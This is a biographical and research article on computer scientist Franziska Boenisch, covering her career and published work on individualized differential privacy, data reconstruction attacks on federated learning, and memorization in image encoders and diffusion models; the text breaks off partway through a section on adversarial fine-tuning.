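# Franziska Boenisch: career and research on privacy in machine learning

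## Career, collaborators and awards

Franziska Boenisch is a German computer scientist who studies how machine learning models leak their training data and how to prevent it. She is a tenure-track faculty member at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarland, where she and Adam Dziedzic lead the SprintML Lab.

Training data leakage is the exposure of information about a model's training examples through the model or its training process. Boenisch explains on her home page that some attacks recover parts of the training data from a model's parameters, while a membership inference attack tries only to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Membership inference can still do harm, because if a clinic trains a model on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. Much of Boenisch's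 recent work concerns foundation models, which are large models that can leak data from both pretraining, when developers train them on broad data, and adaptation, when developers adjust them to particular tasks.

### Berlin and Fraunhofer AISEC

Boenisch studied computer science at Freie Universität Berlin, where she earned her bachelor's degree in 2017 and her master's in 2019, with an exchange semester in Eindhoven. She first encountered machine learning during these studies and was "hooked straight away", she said in a CISPA podcast. Her early jobs in the field did not involve privacy. According to her CV, she spent three months of 2016 in Taiwan programming neural networks to classify pictures of food, and from September 2017 to January 2019 she was a research assistant to Tim Landgraf at the university's Dahlem Center for Machine Learning and Robotics. Her first paper, in 2018, came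 from her work with Landgraf and describes a way to track every bee in a honey bee colony over its lifetime, using learned models to match sightings of the same bee.

Boenisch's first publication on privacy was a short 2019 paper on the use of differential privacy in machine learning. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change a computation's output. In September 2019 she joined Fraunhofer AISEC, an institute for applied security research, as a researcher under Marian Margraf. She worked there on industrial and academic data protection projects while teaching at Freie Universität Berlin, where her courses included one on measuring privacy in machine learning (*Franziska Boenisch, M.Sc*, Freie Universität Berlin). She finished her doctorate at the university in 2022 with the thesis "Secure and Private Machine Learning". During these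 years she also began working on individualized privacy, which gives each person or data point its own level of protection.

### The 2021 survey of practitioners

One project from Boenisch's AISEC years studied the people who build machine learning models. In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues asked how practitioners learn about security and privacy threats, what increases that knowledge, and how much they use existing protections.

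In a pilot, 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students described in their own words the threats and defenses they knew. The team used their answers to list four attacks and fourteen defenses. The attacks were inversion (rebuilding training data from a model), poisoning (corrupting the training data), evasion (crafting inputs that make a model err) and impersonation (crafting inputs that pass for someone else's). The main questionnaire had 25 questions and ran online from July to October 2020. It included a short explanation of each attack so that respondents wouldn't mark a familiar idea as unknown because they didn't recognize its name.

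Of 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 completed the questionnaire. The team removed the students, which left 83 practitioners. Of these, 80 had at least a bachelor's degree, 73 were employed, and 49 had one to three years of experience with machine learning.

To compare participants, the team computed an awareness score from 13 of the 18 attacks and defenses using factor analysis, which estimates a hidden quantity from answers that tend to vary together. Scores ran from 0 for the least aware participant to 1 for the most aware. The median was 0.389, and a quarter of participants scored below 0.173. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that awareness was relatively low, but the score alone cannot establish this because it only measures participants relative to one another. The individual answers are better evidence, since about 24% of participants had never heard of any of the four attacks.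 Up to half had put ordinary security measures such as access control in place, but most did not know the methods meant for privacy, such as differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. About half knew the software library TensorFlow Privacy, and fewer knew each of the seven other libraries on the list.

The team also tested which factors were linked to awareness. Each p-value below, corrected for the number of tests, is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no link.

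| Possible influence on awareness | Result | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work with machine learning | correlation of 0.36 | 0.005 |
| Developing models or tools, as opposed to applying libraries | developers scored higher | 0.018 |
| Size of the company | no significant difference | 0.109 |
| Whether the data relate to individuals | no significant difference | 0.194 |
| Belief that securing models is important | correlation of 0.073 | 0.62 |
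| Level of education | no significant difference | 0.827 |

Sixty-five percent of participants called the security of their models important or very important, but that opinion was almost unrelated to what they knew. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the questionnaire's introduction stated its subject. The result on education is consistent with where participants had learned about the subject, as 25 named university as a source, compared with 61 who named practice and 56 who named self-study.

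The last questions were about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Most of the 64 participants who worked in an EU country said it had not changed their machine learning work, though many had changed how they stored, collected or documented data in general. Their most frequent worry was the right to be forgotten, because they did not know how to apply it to a model. Several left the matter to their cloud provider, including one who wrote of having "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service.

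The sample has obvious weaknesses, since most participants worked in Europe and all were unpaid volunteers, who probably cared about the subject more than their colleagues did. This self-selection would make the true level of awareness lower than the measured one, so it does not undermine the main finding. The null results are less reliable, because with 83 people the team could easily have missed a moderate effect. Boenisch and colleagues doubted that the result on company size would hold more widely.

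Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) later questioned 139 industry practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influences how people perceive threats. The 2021 survey is still often cited as evidence that practitioners know little about the subject. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), for example, cites it and attributes much of this lack of knowledge to how little universities teach. However, the survey's answers date from two years before ChatGPT, when the profession was smaller.

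### Toronto

Boenisch's CV also lists a research internship from July 2021 to March 2022, with no host given. It was almost certainly with Nicolas Papernot, who specializes in machine learning security and privacy at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research center in the same city. An undated member list for his group, the CleverHans Lab, includes Boenisch as "Research Intern", and the dates of her papers fit. Her first paper with Papernot and Dziedzic appeared in December 2021. It was on leaks in federated learning, in which users keep their raw data and send a central server only the model updates computed from it. A second paper with Papernot, on limits to membership inference, followed in February 2022. Its other two authors, Anvith Thudi and Ilia Shumailov, are on the same member list. She kept her post at AISEC throughout, and it is unclear how much of the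 internship she spent in Canada.

At the end of August 2022, after completing her doctorate, she moved to the Vector Institute, where she spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow under Papernot.

### CISPA and the SprintML Lab

Boenisch told Koltermann (2023), in *Our new Faculty*, that she had only just started in Toronto, was not looking for a job and wanted to stay in Canada for at least one more year. Then Yang Zhang, a CISPA faculty member she knew, emailed her about the last round of applications for the center's tenure-track program. She said the offer was too good to refuse, and that the professorship came "a year or two earlier than I had expected". She was drawn to CISPA because security researchers and machine learning researchers work there side by side. She started on 1 September 2023, and CISPA still listed her as tenure-track faculty in September 2026.

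Dziedzic joined CISPA on the same day, and the two founded SprintML, which stands for "Secure, Private, Robust, Interpretable, and Trustworthy Machine Learning". Dziedzic had completed a doctorate at the University of Chicago on compressing neural networks and their inputs, then worked as a postdoc in Toronto from 2020 to 2023, also with Papernot, according to CISPA. Boenisch told Koltermann that the lab wants to keep predictions as accurate as possible while taking account of things that matter to society, such as privacy. At the start, the two leads were looking for doctoral students, postdocs and interns, and aimed for a team of ten.

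In *A self-portrayal of GI Junior Fellow Franziska Boenisch*, Boenisch says she wrote her first paper on memorization (a model's retention of specific training examples, which it may later reproduce) with her first doctoral student. Wenhao Wang was first author of that paper and of two more on the same subject. Dariush Wahdany, Antoni Kowalczuk, Jan Dubiński, Michel Meintz, Bihe Zhao, Xun Wang and Lorenzo Rossi have each been first author of papers with both lab leads, which suggests but does not prove that they joined the lab.

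### Co-authors

Boenisch's co-authors changed with each post. In October 2025, her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 33 journal and conference papers, excluding her thesis and preprints. These papers are counted by period below.

| Years of publication | Papers | With Papernot | With Dziedzic | With Michael Backes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022–2023 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
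| 2024–October 2025 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

She wrote three of the first seven papers alone, including a review of watermarking, which owners of a model can use to prove that someone has stolen it. Her co-authors on the others came from Landgraf's group, from Fraunhofer and from a project on weaknesses in software that anonymizes databases. Her turn toward Toronto shows in the changing author list of one paper. Boenisch and Christopher Mühl posted a preprint on individualized privacy in February 2022, and Dziedzic, Roy Rinberg and Jannis Ihrig had joined them by the time the journal version came out in 2023. She wrote the next paper on the subject with Mühl, Rinberg, Dziedzic and Papernot.

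Dziedzic has been Boenisch's constant collaborator since the move to Saarland. He co-authored every paper from 2025 and 2026 in ML Anthology's *Boenisch, Franziska*, a list of her publications at machine learning venues, and Papernot co-authored none of them. Papers take a year or more to appear, so some of the joint work from 2024 began in Toronto. Backes first appears in the list in 2024, as a co-author of papers on memorization and on the private adaptation of language models. He is CISPA's founding director and is leaving the center, according to a September report in Rhein-Zeitung, *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026).

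Other collaborators have worked with Boenisch repeatedly on a single subject. Dominik Hintersdorf, Lukas Struppek and Kristian Kersting worked with her and Dziedzic on two studies of memorization in image generators, one from 2024 and one that appeared at a conference in 2026. She has written with Shahrzad Kiani and Stark Draper about privacy when several groups or users train models together.

### Awards

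CISPA's page on Boenisch lists four selected awards, all from her time at the center. The 2024 Busy Beaver Award is evidently a teaching prize, as the page lists it beside her course on differential privacy at Saarland University. In the same year, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computer science society, made her a Junior-Fellow, a distinction for early-career researchers. This led to the self-portrayal in which she set out her research plans.

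In 2025, the European Research Council (ERC) awarded Boenisch a Starting Grant to fund Privacy4FMs, her project on privacy in foundation models. In November 2026, idw's *ERC Starting Grant für Adam Dziedzic* (2026) reported that Dziedzic had also won a Starting Grant, worth about €1.5 million over five years, for work on tracing where the data in generative AI come from and where they go.

Also in 2025, the Werner-von-Siemens-Ring Foundation named her a Werner-von-Siemens-Fellow. The fellowship honors people who have achieved a great deal in research and teaching early in their careers and who think across disciplines. It comes with €10,000 and access to the foundation's network. CISPA's Scientific Award Board nominated her (Koltermann, 2025, *CISPA-Faculty Dr. Franziska Boenisch appointed Werner-von-Siemens-Fellow*). Boenisch saw the fellowship as recognition of her work on individualized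 privacy in particular.

Her other biographical notes list three honors missing from CISPA's selection, all for work she did in Berlin. From 2019 to 2021 she held a TALENTA Start grant, which the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft gives to outstanding women at the start of their research careers. According to her Vector Institute biography, the German Industrial Research Foundation gave her a prize for her research on privacy in machine learning. This may be the third prize she lists in her CV for 2020, from Forum Junge Spitzenforscher ("forum for young top researchers"), a competition for applied AI research. Her doctoral thesis won the Fraunhofer ICT Dissertation Award in 2023.

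## Work begun in Berlin and Toronto: individual privacy levels and leaks in federated learning

Boenisch's research in Berlin and Toronto included individualized privacy, a defense that allows different privacy levels for different people, and an attack that recovers users' data from federated learning. Companies had promoted federated learning as a way to keep those data private.

### What ε measures

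Differential privacy compares two runs of the same computation, one on a dataset D and the other on a dataset D′ that differs from D in one person's record. A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set R of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

The number ε is the privacy level. A smaller ε means stronger protection because it forces the two probabilities closer together. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails.

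The value of ε limits how confident an observer can become that a developer trained a model on a certain person's record. If δ is 0, training with the record is at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given model as training without it. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) confident that the developer used the record, which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 95% at ε = 3.

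Stronger protection requires more noise during training, which makes the model less accurate. A single ε for the whole dataset has to satisfy the person who wants the most protection, so the model learns less than it could from everyone else. Earlier surveys of internet users had found at least three groups, who wanted strong, average or weak protection. Individualized privacy keeps the inequality above but gives each person their own ε, which applies when D and D′ differ in that person's record. Other researchers had already used this idea for database queries and statistics, and Boenisch extended it to training machine learning models.

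### Individualized PATE

Boenisch developed her first method with Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues in *Individualized PATE* (2022). It builds on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which Papernot and others published in 2017. In PATE, the developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabeled examples, and the developer adds random noise to the vote counts before picking the winning label. The developer then trains a "student" model on the newly labeled examples and releases only the student.

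Each person's record goes to a single teacher, so it can change only one vote, and the noise helps hide that change. Every label still leaks a little information, and the developer has to stop labeling once the total leakage reaches ε. A smaller ε therefore leaves the student with fewer labels to learn from.

The individualized version gives people who accept a larger ε more influence on the vote. In upsampling, the developer copies these people's records and gives the copies to several teachers. In weighting, the developer groups people with the same ε under the same teachers and counts some teachers' votes more heavily. The leakage bound for each label grows with the square of the number of copies or the weight, and the developer tunes these numbers so that every group reaches its ε after about the same number of labels. Upsampling can give every record a different ε, but it requires more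 teachers and all the data in one place. Weighting suits hospitals that cannot share patient records, since each can train its own teacher.

The team tested both variants on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Adult (1994 US census records, used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000). In one test, 34% of records had ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. Standard PATE, which had to use ε = 1 for everyone, produced 365 labels on MNIST, compared with 1,333 for upsampling and 1,312 for weighting. In another test, half of the records had ε ≈ 0.69 and half had ε ≈ 2.77. Weighting raised the student's accuracy from 88.7% to 96.32% on MNIST and from 79.85% to 82.84% on Adult.

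Upsampling was less reliable than the first test suggests. In Mühl and colleagues' table of label counts on MNIST, upsampling falls below standard PATE in three of nine setups, while weighting beats it in all nine. They nevertheless write that both variants constantly outperformed standard PATE. A figure in the same paper also shows 890 labels for upsampling in a setup where the table lists 414.

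People who accept weaker protection also have more influence on what the model predicts. When the team gave ε ≈ 2.77 to all the high earners in the Adult dataset, about a quarter of the records, and kept everyone else at 0.69, the student model's accuracy on high earners rose from 24.78% to 83.59%, while its accuracy on the rest fell from 98.01% to 73.82%. If privacy preferences differ between social groups, individualized privacy could make a model either more or less fair.

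### Individualized DP-SGD

PATE needs public data and many separate models. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the more common way to train with differential privacy, and in *Have it your way* (2023), Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues adapted it to individual privacy levels.

Ordinary training repeatedly draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is used to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD also clips each gradient to a maximum length c, so that no example has too much influence, and adds random noise with standard deviation σc to the sum of the gradients. In a version of differential privacy that makes it easier to add up leakage over many steps, the total is at most 2Iq²α/σ², where I is the number of training steps, q is the chance that a step uses a given example, and α is a parameter of that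 version. Leakage about a person therefore falls if training uses their data less often, or if the noise is larger relative to their gradient.

The Sample variant changes how often training uses each example. The developer starts with the noise that the strictest group would need and works out how often training could use each group's data without exceeding that group's ε. Groups with a larger ε get higher rates, which would make the batches too large. The developer therefore lowers the noise slightly, recalculates all the rates, and repeats this until the average batch is the intended size. Training then adds less noise for the same amount of data, and the strictest group keeps its protection because its data is used less often.

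The Scale variant keeps the sampling rates equal and varies the clipping length. DP-SGD adds noise once to the whole batch, so the developer can't choose different noise for each person. But the same noise hides a short gradient better than a long one, so the developer clips gradients to a shorter length for people with a smaller ε.

The table shows test accuracy when the three groups have ε = 1, 2 and 3. CIFAR10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

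| Dataset | Group shares | DP-SGD, ε = 1 for everyone | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34%, 43%, 23% | 96.75% | 97.81% | 97.78% |
| MNIST | 54%, 37%, 9% | 96.75% | 97.60% | 97.54% |
| SVHN | 34%, 43%, 23% | 83.26% | 85.89% | 85.57% |
| SVHN | 54%, 37%, 9% | 83.26% | 85.14% | 85.08% |
| CIFAR10 | 34%, 43%, 23% | 52.77% | 57.86% | 58.03% |
| CIFAR10 | 54%, 37%, 9% | 52.77% | 56.83% | 56.65% |

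The gains come from the weaker protection that some people accept, so they shrink when more people want ε = 1. They also recover only a small part of the accuracy lost to differential privacy, since other researchers had reached 92% on CIFAR10 without it. On four further tasks, including text classification, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 5.1 percentage points, and the smallest was within the variation between runs. The team simulated people's preferences by assigning privacy levels at random, because it had no suitable dataset of real preferences.

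Boenisch and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack to check whether the levels make a practical difference. They used a CIFAR10 model for which half of the examples had ε = 10 and half had ε = 20. The attack scored 0.537 on the better protected half (ε = 10) and 0.581 on the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores were close to guessing.

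### Objections to individual levels

A person's choice of ε may reveal private information. In a medical dataset, for example, people with cancer might ask for stronger protection, so anyone who learned their ε could guess their diagnosis. Boenisch and colleagues reply that only the developer needs to know the levels, and the developer already has the data. They add that outsiders would struggle to work out the levels from the finished model, because existing methods for estimating a model's ε require training 1,000 to 100,000 comparison models. This second argument relies on such attacks being impractical today, so it is weaker than a mathematical guarantee.

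People may also misjudge their own risk, or a company may nudge them toward weak protection. The team suggests that people choose between categories such as "high", "medium" and "low", while a regulator or ethics committee sets the numerical value of each.

Another objection, raised in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026), is that under Sample one person's risk can depend on what other people choose. When many people choose strict levels, training uses their data less often and everyone else's more often, to keep the average batch the same size. Each person's ε and δ still hold, but they describe only one point on a curve, since the same training run satisfies the definition for many pairs of values. Two training runs can share one point and protect people differently at the others.

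Kaiser and colleagues calculated how well the best possible membership inference attack could do against people with ε = 8. The gap between its true positive and false positive rates ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on the number of other people and their privacy levels. The team then tested attacks in which a central party or a group of colluding participants chose privacy levels to expose someone else. These attacks succeeded against 62% of the people they targeted. The team used a δ of 10⁻¹² in the experiments on how other people's levels affect risk because it made the effect easier to measure, so these experiments may overstate the effect in ordinary use.

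The results undermine the promise that people control their own risk, although everyone's formal guarantee still holds. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to the guarantee to cap the extra risk. A simpler remedy is to use Scale. Its measured effect was about ten times smaller, and its theoretical risk does not depend on other people's levels. In the table above, Scale's accuracy is always within about a third of a percentage point of Sample's, so a developer would lose little accuracy by switching.

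### How a model update can contain the data

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a selection of users, who return gradients computed on a batch of their own data. The server averages the gradients to improve the model. Because users keep their raw data, companies often present the method as private. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues showed that the gradients can contain exact copies of the data.

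The reason is simplest to see in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives the whole input x, such as all the pixel values of an image. A neuron computes y = w·x + b, where training adjusts the weights w and the bias b. It passes y on if y is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If L is the model's error on one example that activates the neuron, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y and ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂b) · x

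The weight gradient is thus the bias gradient times the input x. The user sends both gradients to the server, which can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get x. If the input is (0.2, 0.9) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the weight gradient is (0.1, 0.45), and dividing it by 0.5 returns the input exactly.

Other researchers had already described this for a single example. In a larger batch, the gradients are averages over all the examples, but an example that does not activate a neuron adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. The division therefore recovers an example perfectly if it alone activates the neuron, and produces a blend if several examples do. By chance, some neurons are activated by only one example. With 100 examples per batch and 1,000 neurons, a server that followed the rules and only inspected the gradients could recover about 6% of the images from MNIST, 26%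 from CIFAR10 and 22% from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### What a malicious server can recover

A dishonest server can raise these shares because it controls the model that users receive. It can choose weights that make each neuron respond to very few inputs, so that more neurons respond to exactly one. Boenisch and colleagues call these weights "trap weights". The server can send them to a few users in a few rounds and train the real model the rest of the time, so the final model still works.

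The table shows the share of examples that the attack recovered without any error, using 1,000 neurons. IMDB is a collection of film reviews.

| Examples per batch | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.0% | 91.5% | 59.5% | 100% |
| 50 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 51.6% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 55.6% | 45.7% | 65.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 25.6% | 28.8% | 25.5% |

The abstract's figure of more than 50% for ImageNet with 100 examples per batch requires 3,000 neurons, which raised the share to 57.9%. The attack takes milliseconds, whereas an earlier method, which searches for data that would produce the same gradients, took about an hour to reconstruct one CIFAR10 image, and only approximately.

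The attack has limits. Many image models begin with convolutional layers, which the server must also alter to pass the image through intact. If those layers shrink the image, only a compressed copy can be recovered. Averaging is a stronger obstacle. When the gradients covered 20 MNIST batches of 100 images, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. However, the server chooses the type of model and, in the basic version of federated learning, receives each user's update before averaging. The team also argues that users can't be sure of detecting trap weights, because they don't see the other users' data and so can't tell what honest training would have produced.

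Boenisch and colleagues concluded that it is misleading to market federated learning as minimizing data collection unless it comes with dedicated privacy protection. By her own account, Google, which has used federated learning for its keyboard app, changed how it describes the method after a talk she gave. Her next paper on the subject, from 2023, still cited a Google blog post of February 2022 as an example of the "data minimizing" description. If Google did change its wording later, her talk may not have been the only reason, because other groups had published similar attacks by then.

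### Defenses that depend on trust

One defense is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update of all users in a round. Developers can pair it with distributed differential privacy, in which each user adds a small share of noise and the shares together provide the intended protection. With M users in a round, each adds noise with variance σ²c²/(M − 1), whereas a user acting alone would need variance σ²c². In a round of 100 users, the standard deviation of each user's noise is about a tenth of what they would need on their own.

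Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, showed that this combination fails if the other users are fake. The server decides who takes part in each round, so it can group one target with devices it controls. These devices send zeros and add no noise, so the combined update is the target's own update with one small share of noise. The cryptography still works as designed, but it assumes that enough participants are honest, which users can't check.

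In a test with 50 participants who each held 20 images, the server could isolate 86.7% of the target's images when all the other participants were fake, according to the paper's table (95% in its text). The share fell to 40% with ten real users, including the target, and to zero with 40 real users. The recovered images were noisy, but the same image often appeared in the gradients of many neurons, and averaging these copies made it clearer.

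This attack requires a server operator who can run many fake devices. Boenisch and colleagues consider that realistic because Google researchers had inserted 189 such devices into the training system for Google's keyboard for a research project. That project shows that a company could carry out the attack, but it is not evidence that any company has.

The team advised people to join federated learning only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own device to protect themselves without anyone's help. This second approach, local differential privacy, makes the model less accurate. Users often can't choose it, because the company that runs the server usually also controls the app.

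In *OASIS* (2023), later researchers propose a defense against servers that actively try to reconstruct data. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks, defenses and policy, cites Boenisch's 2021 paper. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs data despite local differential privacy, which Boenisch's team had recommended with conservative settings. The attack's success should depend on how large an ε users accept, because ε sets a mathematical limit on how much any attack can learn.

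## Work at CISPA: how image models memorize their training data

At CISPA, Boenisch has studied where image models store the training examples they memorize and whether developers can remove them. In 2024, she and four co-authors traced an image generator's copies of training pictures to a few neurons. A year later, the same group and a new colleague showed that switching off those neurons does not remove the pictures from the model.

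### Measuring memorization without labels

Boenisch's first paper on memorization, *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024), studied encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Other software can use this representation for tasks such as classification. Developers often train encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. Earlier definitions of memorization required labels because they compared how well models trained with and without an example predicted its label. The paper compared the models' representations of the example instead.

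A good encoder gives similar representations to altered versions of one image, such as different crops. Let f be an encoder whose training data include the image x, and g an encoder trained on the same data without x. If x′ and x″ are two random altered versions of x, and d is the distance between two representations, the memorization score of x is

m(x) = E[d(g(x′), g(x″))] − E[d(f(x′), f(x″))]

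where E is the average over random alterations and training runs. If f places two crops of a photo 0.2 apart and g places them 0.9 apart, the score is 0.7, because only the encoder that trained on the photo treats the crops alike. If both encoders place them 0.2 apart, the score is zero. The photo is then simply easy to represent, and f did not need to memorize it.

Training a new encoder for every image would take too much computation, so the team trained f and g on the same 40,000 images from CIFAR10, plus 5,000 more that were different for each encoder. The team also rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. The images used to train only f averaged 0.307, and the shared images averaged almost exactly zero. Images used to train neither encoder should also average about zero, but they averaged 0.100, so small differences in score may have causes other than memorization. Unusual images had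 the highest scores.

### Why some memorization helps

To find out whether memorization is useful, Wang and colleagues removed the most memorized images from the training data, trained the encoder again and tested it on later tasks. Removing the 20,000 most memorized ImageNet images lowered classification accuracy from 69.89% to 66.51%, while removing 20,000 random images lowered it to 67.58%. On a task of labeling every region of a photograph, the score fell from 45.4 to 43.8, compared with 44.4 for random removal. The differences between the two kinds of removal are small, and the one in accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs, but the same pattern appeared with other datasets and tasks.

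The experiment shows that memorized images are valuable training examples, a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. An encoder may learn things from unusual images that it does not learn from common ones, whether or not it memorizes them. The team also added a penalty that kept the representations of altered versions of the same image apart, and both memorization and accuracy fell. However, this penalty works against the aim of the training, so it could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorization.

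The finding implies that developers can't remove all memorization without losing accuracy, and that people with unusual data face the greatest privacy risk. An encoder does not output pictures, but EncoderMI, an earlier membership inference attack, exploits the same consistency between altered versions of an image that the score measures. Training with differential privacy at ε = 8 cut the average score from 0.307 to 0.107, but accuracy fell from 69.40% to 33.66%. Not all memorization was useful, though. Accuracy leveled off after a few hundred passes through the data while memorization kept rising, so a developer who stops training at that point avoids some memorization with little loss of accuracy.

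Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, then looked for the places where encoders memorize. For each unit (a neuron or a channel), they found the training image that activated it most and compared that activation, μ_max, with the unit's average activation on all other images, μ_rest:

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A value of 1 means the unit responds to a single image, and 0 means it responds equally to all of them. Average memorization rose with depth, but every part of the encoder contained units with high values. Switching off the 10% of units with the highest values in each layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 from 70.44% to 53.04%, while switching off random units reduced it to 58.09%.

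### NeMo: a few neurons per copied image

The results looked very different for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model, using 500 captions known to trigger memorized images. Some of these captions produce verbatim copies of a training image. Others produce "template" copies, which repeat the image's composition but vary in some details.

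Their method, NeMo, uses the model's first step to detect memorization. With an ordinary prompt, this step depends heavily on the starting noise, but with a memorized prompt it heads toward the same picture every time. NeMo compares first steps from different starting noise and treats a prompt as memorized if their similarity exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions.

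NeMo searches for the responsible neurons in the "value" layers of cross-attention, the mechanism through which the text guides the image. It first switches off every neuron whose activation is more than five standard deviations from its normal level. If the first steps remain too similar, NeMo gradually lowers this cutoff and also switches off the most active neurons in each layer until the similarity falls below the threshold. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and leaves off only those that would push the similarity back above the threshold if switched on. This second stage reduced the median number of neurons per verbatim image from 26.5 to 4, and per template image from 674.5 to 21. For 28 verbatim images, NeMo found only one neuron.

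The team measured copying with a model that scores how similar two images are. A score above 0.7 usually counts as a copy. For training images memorized verbatim, switching off the chosen neurons lowered the median similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 0.80. Standard measures of image quality barely changed on ordinary prompts, even with 750 neurons off.

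Adding four random tokens (pieces of text) to each prompt also reduced the similarity to 0.09. But anyone running a published model on their own computer can skip that step, whereas pruning changes the model itself by removing neurons or weights. Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that developers could release pruned models "without additional safeguards" against memorization.

Partial copies were harder to remove. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), Di, Lu and colleagues, including Boenisch, compared the foreground and background of each image separately. The methods they tested included NeMo, and most of them removed over 90% of verbatim copies, but copied foregrounds persisted. This matters because a foreground may show a person or a copyrighted object. The team also found that one prompt could produce copies of up to 17 training images, so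 a method that links each prompt to only one image can miss some.

### DoRI: copies that return after pruning

NeMo's evidence came from tests with the original captions. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether other inputs could still make the pruned model produce the copies. A diffusion model converts each caption into an array of numbers called an embedding. The team's method, DoRI, changes these numbers directly instead of searching for a new caption. It adds noise to the memorized image, has the pruned model predict that noise, and adjusts the embedding to make the prediction more accurate.

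With enough adjustment, an embedding can make the model draw almost any picture, memorized or not. Reliably forcing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps, so the team stopped after 50. The table shows the results for verbatim images, including results for Wanda, another pruning method. An image counts as copied if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7.

| Model | Input | Average similarity | Images copied |
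|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original captions | 0.90 | 98% |
| Pruned with NeMo | original captions | 0.33 | 20% |
| Pruned with NeMo | DoRI embeddings | 0.91 | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda | original captions | 0.20 | 0% |
| Pruned with Wanda | DoRI embeddings | 0.76 | 72% |
| Original, tested on images it had not memorized | DoRI embeddings | 0.48 | 0% |

The last row is the control. It shows that 50 steps are too few to put a new picture into the embedding, so the copies must come from the model. Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave similar results, with DoRI recovering every tested image after NeMo and 53% after Wanda. Wanda did remove the images when it cut 10% of the weights instead of 1%, but this badly damaged the model's other output. Repeated rounds of NeMo still failed to remove them.

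Kowalczuk and colleagues then tested the assumption behind pruning that each memorized image is stored in its own place in the model. They started from 100 random embeddings and adjusted each to produce the same memorized image. All 100 then produced it, and they were farther apart than at the start, so the inputs that reproduce a memorized image do not cluster around its caption.

Next, the team compared the activations these embeddings caused in the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune. If the image were stored in one location, the activations should have been similar. They differed about as much as activations for captions of different memorized images, although slightly less in the layers Wanda prunes.

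The team also ran each pruning method on different embeddings for the same image and measured how much the selected weights overlapped. For Wanda, the overlap was below 60% in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 60% in the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons. It was above 80% in every other layer, but that figure is misleading because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the team counted this as perfect agreement.

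Kowalczuk and colleagues also note that NeMo selected weights in four layers and Wanda in all seven. This is weak evidence against a single location, because the two methods search different types of layers and so could never select the same weights. The disagreement within each method is more persuasive. Even so, the tests show only that many routes lead to the same image and that neither method finds a part shared by all the routes. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could still be local in components they did not try to prune.

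### Removing images by fine-tuning the whole model

As an alternative to pruning, the team proposed adversarial fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights. The developer first uses a pruned model to generate substitutes that resemble each memorized image without copying it. During training, DoRI keeps finding new embeddings that trigger the original, and the model learns to produce a substitute in response. For a substitute x̃ with added noise ε, the training minimizes

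‖ε − ε_θ(x̃_t, t, y_adv)‖²

where x̃_t is the noisy substitute at step t, y_adv is the embedding found by DoRI, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of the noise. The developer also trains on ordinary images to preserve the model's general ability.

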